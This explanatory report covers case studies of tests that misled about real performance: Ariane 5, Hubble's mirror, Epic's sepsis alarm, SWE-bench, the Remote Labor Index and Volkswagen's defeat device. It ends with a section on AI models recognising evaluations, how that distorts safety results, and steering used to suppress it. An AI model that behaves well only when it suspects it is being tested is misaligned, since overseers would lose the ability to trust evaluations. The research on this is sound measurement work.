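The specification required a unit to shut down on any such error. The designers had in mind random hardware faults, which a backup unit can cover. But the backup ran identical software on the same flight and had shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds earlier. The main unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the rocket's computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened, and aerodynamic forces tore the boosters away from the main stage.

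Engineers had examined this kind of error and found seven variables that could overflow. They protected only four, partly to keep the unit's computer below 80 per cent of its capacity. They left the other three unprotected because they reasoned that those values either had a physical limit or a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this reasoning. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

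The tests followed the specification. The supplier tested the unit against vibration and other environmental conditions at levels beyond what it expected on Ariane 5. No test ran the unit through Ariane 5's countdown and flight path, although the supplier could have done this on the ground by feeding in simulated acceleration signals and turning the unit on a table.

Simulations of the whole flight could also have revealed the fault. The project had planned to connect the real units for these simulations, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead. Its reasons included that the units had already qualified on their own and that the test electronics could not match their precision. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the decision was wrong, because the simulations were meant to test the system as a whole and engineers could check the precision in other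 ways. After the accident, investigators ran the units' software with the actual flight path, and it failed in the same way.

The board's recommendations included putting trajectory data into specifications and test requirements, and checking the range of values that each variable in the flight software could take. It also criticised the view that software is correct until shown to be faulty. Ariane 4's successful flights had made that view easy to hold, but they were evidence only about flights like Ariane 4's.

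The Japanese company ispace made a similar mistake on its first attempt to land on the Moon, on 26 April 2023. According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), the lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second as planned, but it was still about 5 kilometres above the surface, while its software estimated the altitude as zero. The lander kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then it fell.

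On the way, the lander had passed over the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 kilometres high, and its sensors correctly measured a sharp rise in altitude. The software had a filter that rejected any reading far from its own estimate, in case a sensor broke, so it rejected the correct readings from then on. Ariane 5 had lacked a protection it needed, but the lander failed because its protection depended on an assumption about the ground below.

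That assumption had suited the original destination, Lacus Somniorum, which SpaceNews described as a plain with few craters. After the critical design review in February 2021, ispace moved the landing to Atlas Crater to get more benefit from the mission for itself and its customers. It ran many landing simulations, but they did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route.

### The sepsis alarm

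Hospitals show clearly how shift affects an AI system in everyday use, because patients differ from place to place and staff eventually learn who was ill. The most studied example is the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, whose software runs the medical records of many American hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

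*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals, covering 38,455 stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 per cent.

The researchers evaluated the scores by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. With an alarm threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67 per cent) and raised an alarm in 18 per cent of all stays. About 12 per cent of the alarms were correct.

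Differences in Michigan's patients explain only part of the gap. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when clinicians acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one in government statistics and removed scores that came after clinicians had intervened. Its figure therefore reflects both a new population and a stricter measure, and the study doesn't show how much each contributed.

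In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alarm because nurses reported that it sounded too often. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first Covid-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alarm on a given day rose from 9 to 21 per cent. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which could explain the higher share. But the number of alarms also rose by 43 per cent, even though there were 35 per cent fewer patients. The study did not check whether the alarms were correct, so it shows a heavier burden on staff but not that the model became less accurate.

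Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different kind of model that each customer can retrain on data from its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems, all of which had retrained it. The researchers set the alarm threshold at each system to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, so that they could compare the systems fairly.

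| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold score | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. The old version's AUC on the same patients was between 0.65 and 0.84, and between 7 and 14 per cent of its alarms were right.

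MetroHealth had the best AUC of the four, and its alarm did not go off for 96 per cent of patients without sepsis. Yet four out of five alarms there were false, because so few of its patients had sepsis. If sepsis had been as common there as in Oregon and nothing else had changed, about half the alarms would have been correct. The thresholds also differ. A score of 20 would have set off the alarm at Michigan but not at the other three, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could catch far more or far fewer cases than it intended.

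The 60 per cent figure also excludes some patients. The model cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out people who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the alarm caught about 42 per cent of cases there.

A model retrained on local patients can keep performing well for at least a year. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the second version at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts. The researchers trained it on visits from early 2023 and tested it on 198,494 visits between March and August 2024. Its AUC was 0.89, and they found no decline from week to week. They hid the scores from clinicians, so the alarm could not influence the treatment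 it was being compared with.

Even so, the overall AUC of 0.89 depends on the mix of patients. Two-thirds of the visits were by people whom the emergency department examined and sent home. The AUC was 0.92 for these patients but 0.75 for those admitted from the emergency department. A hospital that used the alarm only on its wards would therefore get a lower AUC than 0.89.

Epic also offers a model for children, in whom sepsis is much rarer. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reported in October 2026 that a study of 166,943 visits to eight emergency departments in New York found only 189 cases. The model found 36 per cent of them, and 3 per cent of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that it raised no alarm in roughly 99 per cent of visits without sepsis, which would sound excellent on its own. It found only 22 per cent of the cases among Black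 children. Epic replied that the study defined sepsis differently from the model, and that each customer checks and configures the model for its own patients. It also pointed to a hospital in Atlanta where children with sepsis received fluids faster after the model was introduced.

Epic said in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version of its sepsis model and that more than 100 were still using the first. A review of 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools put the sepsis model's average AUC at 0.65, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic objected that most of those studies had tested its first-generation models. This is a fair defence of the new version, but the findings are still relevant to patients at hospitals that use the old one.

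### New wordings and new languages

Benchmarks for language models usually ask each question in a single wording, while users phrase the same question in many ways. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this difference matters, using 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, two in mathematics and one in general knowledge. One AI model rewrote each problem in different ways, such as making it more polite, changing the names or setting it in an artist's studio. A second model discarded any version whose right answer had changed, which left about 20 per problem. A third marked the answers of the eight models being tested, all open models of modest size.

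Microsoft's Phi-4 model scored 93.4 per cent on a set of school arithmetic problems in their original wording. It solved 99.2 per cent of the problems in at least one wording, but only 38.2 per cent in every wording. Across all the models and benchmarks, the gap between these last two measures averaged 75 percentage points.

Phi-4 may still be right on most rewordings of most problems, and a user who asks once should expect better than 38 per cent accuracy. A model that got each wording right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would get all 20 right only 36 per cent of the time. Thakur and colleagues also found that strong models lost more from rewording than they gained, while weak models often gained more than they lost. This is partly because a model already at 93.4 per cent can gain at most 6.6 points.

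The result also depended on which AI models wrote, checked and marked the new versions. With other models in these roles, the average share of problems that a tested model got right at first but missed in some other wording fell from 46 per cent to between 34 and 36 per cent. The ranking of the tested models hardly changed. But no people checked the rewordings, and some of the failures may be due to versions that were confusing or had lost a detail.

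Some newer benchmarks test this kind of consistency directly. In November 2026 Google released Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 elementary questions in text and images. According to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, it measures whether a model can solve a task, and slight variations of it, "every single time". Google reported that the leading models had made significant progress on it over the previous six months, but invited the public to submit everyday questions that the models still get wrong.

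A drop in score on reworded questions, often taken as a sign that a model memorised the benchmark during training, may partly reflect sensitivity to wording. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), models sometimes failed on a paraphrase after getting the original right. In many other cases they failed on the original and got the paraphrase right, which memorising the original could not explain.

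Other results change little when the test is reworded. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether chatbots misuse what they remember about a user, for instance by bringing a fact from one part of the user's life into an unrelated conversation. On 50 of its cases, Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed 36 per cent of the time with the original text and 34 per cent with a paraphrase. Llama 4 Maverick went from 70 to 64 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro from 68 to 76. Each case is worth two points, so no model's number of failures changed by more than four. This kind of test measures a habit that shows up in many wordings, which may be why its results were steadier than those from a set of sums with one right answer each.

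A change of language is a larger shift than a change of wording, and models now differ greatly in how much their scores drop. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asia, compares performance in English with performance in languages with little training text. Gemini 3.7 Flash's score fell only from 99.2 to 96.4 on mathematics and from 86.5 to 86.1 on science, while open models' scores fell much further. On an error score for translation into and out of the less common languages, where lower is better, the best models scored 3.5 and two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, scored 17.6 and 14.8.

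*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found a sharper divide by having models translate texts through a series of languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 91.0 on sequences of widely used languages and 89.9 on moderately common ones, but only 75.4 on African and South American languages with little training text. The next-best model scored 43.7 on the last group. A developer who tested only on the first two groups would have seen similar scores and no sign of the drop on the third.

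Agents also perform worse outside English, though much of the loss is in consistency. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) gave AI agents the same tasks in English and in ten other languages. Claude Opus 4.7 did 14.0 points worse in the other languages when it had one attempt. The gap narrowed to 9.1 points when one success in three attempts was enough, and widened to 17.5 when all three had to succeed. So the agent could often do the task in another language, but someone who used it every day would notice the difference more than a single test suggests. Some of the gap may also come from errors in translating the tasks. *OmnilingualGAIA2* compared two sets of translations, and two open agents both did worse on the weaker set. A translated benchmark may therefore measure translation errors along with the model's ability, and people writing in their own language won't introduce those errors.

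## When the test measures something other than success in use

A test can use the right version of a system, realistic conditions and typical inputs, and still mislead because of its pass mark. The mark usually stands in for a result that is harder to measure, and a system can reach the mark without producing that result. The main mirror of the Hubble Space Telescope, for example, passed its test by a wide margin even though it had been ground to the wrong shape.

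### Hubble's mirror

Two months after Hubble's launch in April 1990, NASA announced that the telescope would not focus properly. The specification required 70 per cent of a star's light to fall within a circle 0.1 arcseconds in radius (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In orbit, the same share of light was spread over a circle 0.7 arcseconds in radius. The 2.4-metre mirror was too flat away from its centre. The error was ten times the tolerance, according to NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990).

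Opticians shape a mirror by reflecting light from it, polishing the places where the reflection is wrong, and testing again. This is easiest when the mirror is part of a sphere, which Hubble's was not. Perkin-Elmer, which made the mirror, therefore used a null corrector, a device that makes a mirror of the right shape look like a sphere in the test. The corrector thus determines the shape to which the mirror is polished. Perkin-Elmer designed a new kind with two small mirrors and a lens, and the spaces between them had to be correct to a hundredth of a millimetre.

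The lens was 1.3 millimetres out of place. Staff had set its position by bouncing light off the polished end of a metal rod. A cap with a small hole fitted over that end, and some of the cap's non-reflecting coating had broken away near the hole. The investigating board thought the operator had probably caught light from the cap instead of the rod. The adjusting screws could not move the lens far enough to reach the measured position, so staff added spacers and did not measure the position again.

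Perkin-Elmer polished the mirror until it matched the template to within 0.014 of a wavelength of light, better than the contract required. But the template was wrong, so the mirror was off by about 0.4 of a wavelength.

Two other instruments had revealed the problem.

| Instrument | What Perkin-Elmer used it for | What it showed | Its accuracy, in wavelengths, as the board later calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
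| Reflective null corrector (the new design) | Final shaping and approval of the mirror | An excellent mirror | Wrong by about 0.4 |
| Inverse null corrector, which imitates a perfect mirror | Aligning the new device | A distortion in the new device | 0.14 |
| Refractive null corrector, made only of lenses | Early shaping, and measuring the curve at the mirror's centre | A distortion in the finished mirror | 0.02 |

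The staff blamed both distortions on the instruments that had shown them. They regarded the new device as "certified" and the other two as "uncertified", though the board could find no document that certified anything. The other two were less precise by design but easily good enough to detect an error of 0.4. Some people in the division that made the mirror were deeply concerned about the readings, but the board found no sign that they had formally raised the matter outside the division.

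No one tested the image made by the whole telescope, which was what astronomers needed. An end-to-end test at full accuracy would have cost about as much as the telescope's optics, because it could have required two more mirrors at least as large as Hubble's. Managers thought a less accurate test would be meaningless. The board disagreed, while acknowledging that it had the benefit of hindsight, because a much cruder test would have exposed an error this large. Engineers had looked through the assembled telescope using an opening about 0.3 metres wide, but only to check where it focused. NASA also had a spare mirror that Eastman Kodak had made and tested with different instruments, but the project never used it to check Perkin-Elmer's mirror.

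A cheap, rough test of the final result would have been more useful here than a very precise test of a substitute. The project judged possible tests by their precision and did not ask which mistakes each could catch.

The board prohibited any test that might disturb the faulty device. The device was the best remaining record of the mirror's true shape, which engineers would need to design a correction.

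### Marking code by running its tests

Programmers often measure AI models with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source software projects. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, and a few maintainers decide which changes to merge into the official code. Each task begins with a real issue, such as a bug report, that a person has since fixed. An AI agent receives the issue and the code as it was before the fix, then writes its own change, called a patch. A program runs the project's tests, short pieces of code that check whether the software behaves as expected, and counts the patch as correct if they pass. The Decoder noted that AI companies regularly cite the scores as evidence of progress.

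Maintainers want more than that. They will have to read and look after the new code for years, so it should be clear, follow the project's conventions and not break anything that the tests don't cover.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the two standards. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: scikit-learn (machine learning), Sphinx (documentation) and pytest (testing). They reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 of the benchmark's tasks, from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The automatic grader had passed 265 of the patches and failed 31. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged. METR did not tell them who had written each patch.

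The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches, so their judgement clearly varied. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted would score 50 per cent. The adjusted scores were still 24 percentage points below the benchmark's on average, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Roughly half the patches that passed the tests were not fit to merge.

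Some patches were rejected for style, but others broke other code or did not fix the problem, even though they had passed the tests. Models with similar benchmark scores could also have different faults. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

The comparison was harder on the agents than real work would be in one respect, because each agent had only one attempt, while a human contributor can revise a patch after a maintainer objects. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults and does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The comparison was easier on the agents in another respect, because METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to supply. The maintainers also worked without the projects'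 usual automatic checks.

METR found only weak evidence that the gap was widening. Benchmark scores rose about 10 points a year faster than maintainers' scores, but that difference fell to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR counted only models that were the best when released. The study's newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap for today's models is unknown.

Tests can also reject a good solution. OpenAI points out that programmers write the tests in a patch to check one specific change, so the tests may fail a different solution that works equally well. This seems to be the rarer error on SWE-bench Verified, where people had already screened the tasks for unfair tests. Among the 31 patches that failed the tests, which covered 27 issues, METR's maintainers found a valid solution to only one issue.

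### Whether AI saves programmers time

A patch that is fit to merge is useful only if getting it from AI takes less effort than writing it by hand. METR measured this in a randomised trial in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. Both the developers and outside experts had expected AI to speed up the work. At the time, the leading models could complete 40 to 52 per cent of SWE-bench Verified's tasks on their own.

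The trial was a much better measure of usefulness than the benchmark, but developers chose which tasks to enter. One wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they had held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. They also thought it would be a mistake to keep citing the result after another three months, because newer models needed far less guidance.

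METR began a second trial in August 2025, covering more than 800 tasks, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the original developers 18 per cent less time (confidence interval 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and the new developers 4 per cent less (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero change.

METR (2026) does not trust these estimates, because by then many developers were unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants withheld some tasks from the study. One developer finished none of the tasks on which METR did not allow AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

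Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for half of their tasks and makes no difference to the rest, and that all the tasks would take equally long without it. AI then saves 25 per cent of the developer's time. If the developer withholds from the trial two-thirds of the tasks that AI speeds up, only a quarter of the remaining tasks will benefit, and the measured saving will be 12.5 per cent. METR therefore thinks its new figures probably understate the benefit, though it can't tell by how much.

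Time is also a proxy for what people want, which is more or better software. Some developers produced work of different quality with AI, or chose different tasks because they had it. Others started an agent and did something else while it ran, so they could not easily say how long the first task had taken. In a later survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and about the value of the work. METR warns that people answer complicated numerical questions badly, but surveys are cheap and can address questions that are otherwise very hard to study.

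### Judging the finished work

Another approach is to give an AI agent a whole paid job and ask whether the client would accept the result. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, did this with 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers who had already completed them. The projects include architectural plans, animated videos, product designs, games and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and together they represent more than 6,000 hours of work.

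The agent receives the client's brief and accompanying files. Three human judges then compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that work, especially in design, could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of professional standards.

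The judges agreed with one another 94 per cent of the time, but this is weak evidence that their verdicts were right, because nearly everything failed. Two judges who each passed 3 per cent of projects at random would agree just as often. The researchers' own checks are a better reason to trust the verdicts. They rechecked every success, and two of them judged 50 random cases and found no good work that the judges had rejected.

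In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, automated six projects, a rate of 2.5 per cent. Agents delivered corrupt files, drawings made of basic shapes, and in one case a video lasting eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The rate has since risen quickly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Agent or model | Automation rate | Source of the figure |
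|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% | Anthropic |

The rise came partly from better models and partly from a better set-up. In 2025 an agent's attempt at a project cost $2.34 on average, and some agents had a default limit of one hour. For the tests of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It also added a second agent that criticised the work until the first had improved it. The new set-up is a fairer test of what a customer could get now, but it makes the scores from the two years hard to compare.

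Even this index omits much of what freelancers do. It excludes jobs that involve talking with the client, such as tutoring, and jobs that need a team. It also excludes work that nobody can judge immediately, such as improving a website's position in search results, which may take months. The researchers instructed the agents not to ask questions. A freelancer with an unclear brief can ask what the client meant, show a draft and make changes, and clients may value that as much as the final file. The briefs were also unusually complete, because the professional who had done each job supplied them.

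Some omissions make the agents look worse than they are. The researchers excluded most content writing because AI could already do many of those jobs. A score of 41 per cent is therefore the success rate on projects that one person can do alone from a clear brief, in kinds of work that AI had not mastered by 2025. It is not the share of all remote work that AI can do.

The judges also spent only about 11 minutes on each comparison. They could see whether a floor plan matched the sketch, but not whether the builder would have trouble with it later.

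An employer can supply some of what is missing by testing models on its own work, with its own staff as judges. Staff at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, have tried this. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* argues for this kind of subjective judgement because benchmarks keep running into the same bottlenecks. In November 2026, Hong (2026) tested six models on real Epoch tasks for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores. One employer's view of its own kind of work is weak evidence about other jobs, but the judges knew exactly what they needed from the result.

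### When a narrow benchmark is good enough

Realistic tests are slow and expensive. If three people each spend 11.4 minutes on each of 240 projects, judging one model takes about 137 hours, and the researchers expect judging to take longer as the work improves. A computer can run a project's tests thousands of times and apply the same standard each time, so developers who cannot wait for human judges can use these tests to check whether yesterday's change helped.

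A realistic test can also be too hard to be informative. In October 2025, Manus succeeded on six projects and the next two agents succeeded on five each, so one project separated first place from second. To rank the agents, the researchers had to ask judges which of two unsuccessful attempts was closer to what the client wanted. An easier, narrower benchmark would have distinguished the agents with less effort.

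METR itself defends the use of benchmarks to compare models. The best evidence for this use comes from the Center for AI Safety, which built an AI judge to replace the human judges on the Remote Labor Index. It tuned the AI judge on four earlier models until the overall pass rate matched the human judges' rate of about 3 per cent, then tried it on two newer models.

| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
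|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human judges, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement). But it made the newer models look two to three times as good as they were, and it understated the difference between them. The human judges passed a third more of Opus 4.8's projects than of GPT-5.5's, while the AI judge passed only 5 per cent more.

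One brief asked for pictures of a redesigned bathroom, and GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking one that it had made with an image generator. Its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges are still poor at operating 3D software.

A narrow benchmark is a reasonable way to compare models when its errors affect them all about equally. This is often true of two versions of a model from one developer, but it may not be true of models from different companies. GPT-5 and Opus 4, for example, had nearly the same test scores but differed in the quality of their code.

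A failed test also tends to be more informative than a passed one. In METR's study, the maintainers agreed with the grader on 26 of the 27 issues where they reviewed failed patches, but rejected about half of the patches that had passed. A developer can therefore use automated tests to throw out bad patches and ask people to review the rest.

Applying a rule from one benchmark to other work is riskier. In programming, tasks that take people longer are usually harder for AI, which is why METR can describe a model by the length of task it can complete. The Center for AI Safety looked for the same pattern in the Remote Labor Index and did not find it. Models finished some jobs that would take a person hours but failed at quick ones such as transcribing music. This result rests on few successes (38 projects for Fable 5) and could change as models improve.

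To claim that a model will succeed some percentage of the time in real use, a developer needs people to check a sample of the benchmark's verdicts against the result users need, and to repeat the check for new models. The Center for AI Safety's judge was accurate on the models it had been tuned for, but newer models produced work that looked better than it was.

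## When the system can tell that it is being tested

In official emissions tests, a car stands on rollers indoors, and a driver follows a published schedule of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised this procedure and reduced the emission controls the rest of the time. More careful laboratory measurement could not have revealed the problem, because the cars really were clean in the laboratory.

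### Volkswagen's defeat device

About 590,000 diesel cars of model years 2009 to 2016 in the United States had software that detected emissions tests, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software checked signals such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. During a test on rollers, the wheels turn but nobody steers, and the car's speed follows a schedule that Volkswagen's engineers knew in advance. When the signals matched a test, the software ran the emission controls in full. Otherwise it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs.

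Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, found the discrepancy by fitting portable analysers to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary routes. In their 2014 report, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the standard and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed on the rollers. A BMW stayed at or below the standard on most routes, so road driving alone could not explain the Volkswagens' results. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the excess appeared in older and newer cars that cleaned their exhaust by different methods, so one badly designed part was an unlikely cause.

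The measurements did not prove that anyone had cheated. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to correct them, but California's regulators tested the cars again and found that emissions were still high. The company admitted to the software in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation.

On 18 September the EPA formally accused the company of breaking the Clean Air Act. California's Air Resources Board began its own investigation, which it announced in *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The EPA calls such software a "defeat device" because it bypasses or disables a required part of a car's emission controls. In November the EPA accused Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche over larger engines, which emitted up to nine times the standard. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three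 felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

### Europe moves the test onto the road

The European Union had been working on a road test before the scandal, and its member states agreed on limits for the test in October 2015. The car carries a portable analyser on a trip of 90 to 120 minutes in town, on country roads and on a motorway. Traffic, hills and weather vary from trip to trip, so the software has no fixed schedule to recognise.

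The law allows diesel cars 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. From September 2017, new models could emit up to 2.1 times that limit in the road test, or 168 milligrams. From January 2020 the factor for new models was 1.5, or 120 milligrams. Later rules lowered it to 1.43 and then 1.1. Part of the margin allows for the portable analyser being less accurate than laboratory equipment, and the rest gave manufacturers time to adapt.

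In 2014, the International Council on Clean Transportation found that diesel cars built to the 80-milligram limit emitted about seven times that amount on the road. Roadside measurements in European cities have since found much lower emissions from diesels approved under the road test. Manufacturers were also under legal and public pressure after 2015, so the test may not explain all of the improvement. The rules still set bounds for temperature, altitude and driving style, and a car can be dirtier outside them. A manufacturer could design software to exploit those bounds, but it would have to keep the car clean over a much wider range of ordinary driving.

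### Three claims about AI models

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. "Awareness" is a loose word here. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) say they use it only to describe what a model's responses suggest, not to compare models with people. The term covers three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

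| Claim | How researchers measure it | What the measurement leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model can tell a test from real use when someone asks | Show it transcripts of both kinds and ask which each one is | Whether it considers the question when nobody asks |
| The model remarks on being in a test without a prompt | Search its reasoning and answers for such remarks | Whether it recognises other tests silently, and whether recognition matters |
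| The model behaves differently because it recognises the test | Change what the model takes the situation to be, keep the task the same, and compare its behaviour | Whether the change affected anything besides the recognition |

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) provides the best-known evidence that models can tell tests from real use when asked. Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, including benchmarks, real chats and records of agents at work, and asked models which were tests. On AUC, the measure used for the sepsis alarm, guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and a simple human baseline scored 0.92. Both models and people found tests easier to spot among agents' records than among chats. Models also did far better than chance at identifying what a test was for.

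Newer models can also often distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which covers 12 models, the four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, and the leading closed models were well above chance. But a model's answer depends on what it is asked. When asked about the origin of transcripts from two benchmarks, one built from real software bugs and the other from professional work, GPT-5.4 gave a probability above 0.89 that they came from a test. When asked about the motivation behind the same transcripts, it gave a probability between 0 and 0.05. Both answers are defensible, since a benchmark can consist of tasks that somebody once needed done.

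Researchers usually count a model's unprompted remarks about being tested by having a second model read its reasoning. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored each transcript 0 for no sign of awareness, 1 for a weak or ambiguous sign, 2 for an explicit remark, or 3 if the tested model adapted its strategy. The count depends heavily on the scenarios and the judge. A summary of a talk on the subject gives 1 to 2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent for an experimental OpenAI model. Because the models come from different companies, the two figures do not measure growth in one line of models.

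A model's ability to recognize tests and its tendency to remark on them can also change separately. During part of one model's training, OpenAI found that it increasingly remarked on being in a test but became no better at classifying transcripts as tests or not when asked.

### How much awareness could distort a result

Suppose that a model recognises a share *a* of its tests and mistakes a share *b* of its real tasks for tests. It misbehaves at a rate *m* when it takes the situation for a test and at a rate *n* when it does not. Then:

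- misbehaviour in tests = a × m + (1 − a) × n
- misbehaviour in use = b × m + (1 − b) × n

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the amount by which the tests understate the problem, (a − b) × (n − m).

If a model recognises 80 per cent of its tests, mistakes 10 per cent of its real work for tests, and misbehaves 1 per cent of the time when it suspects a test and 5 per cent otherwise, it will misbehave in 1.8 per cent of tests and 4.6 per cent of real work. If the two rates of misbehaviour are equal, the tests are accurate even when the model recognises every one of them. If the model behaves worse when it suspects a test, the tests make it look more dangerous than it is. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" for behaving the same whether or not the model suspects a test. Anthropic asks for this in the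 published principles it uses to train Claude.

Researchers cannot find *m* and *n* just by sorting test runs by whether the model remarked on the test. Models may remark more often in crude scenarios, and crude scenarios may also be easier to handle well. To isolate the effect, researchers have to change what the model takes the situation to be while keeping the scenario the same.

### Suppressing the signal inside the model

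One way to do this is steering, which changes a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as they process text. Researchers record the activations for test-like text and for ordinary text, and use the difference to find a direction *c* that separates the two. While the model works on a new task, they add a multiple of *c* to its activations *h*, so that *h* becomes *h* + α × *c*. A positive α strengthens the signal of a test, and a negative α weakens it.

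Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did well on safety evaluations but often remarked on tests, so Anthropic examined it using steering. Anthropic first looked for internal features that had grown stronger during alignment training, the stage meant to make the model behave as intended. Many of these features concerned fakery, such as "fake or suspicious content", fictional content and machine-generated text. Anthropic then steered the model by suppressing some of them and ran the tests again. Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, described the experiment in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025).

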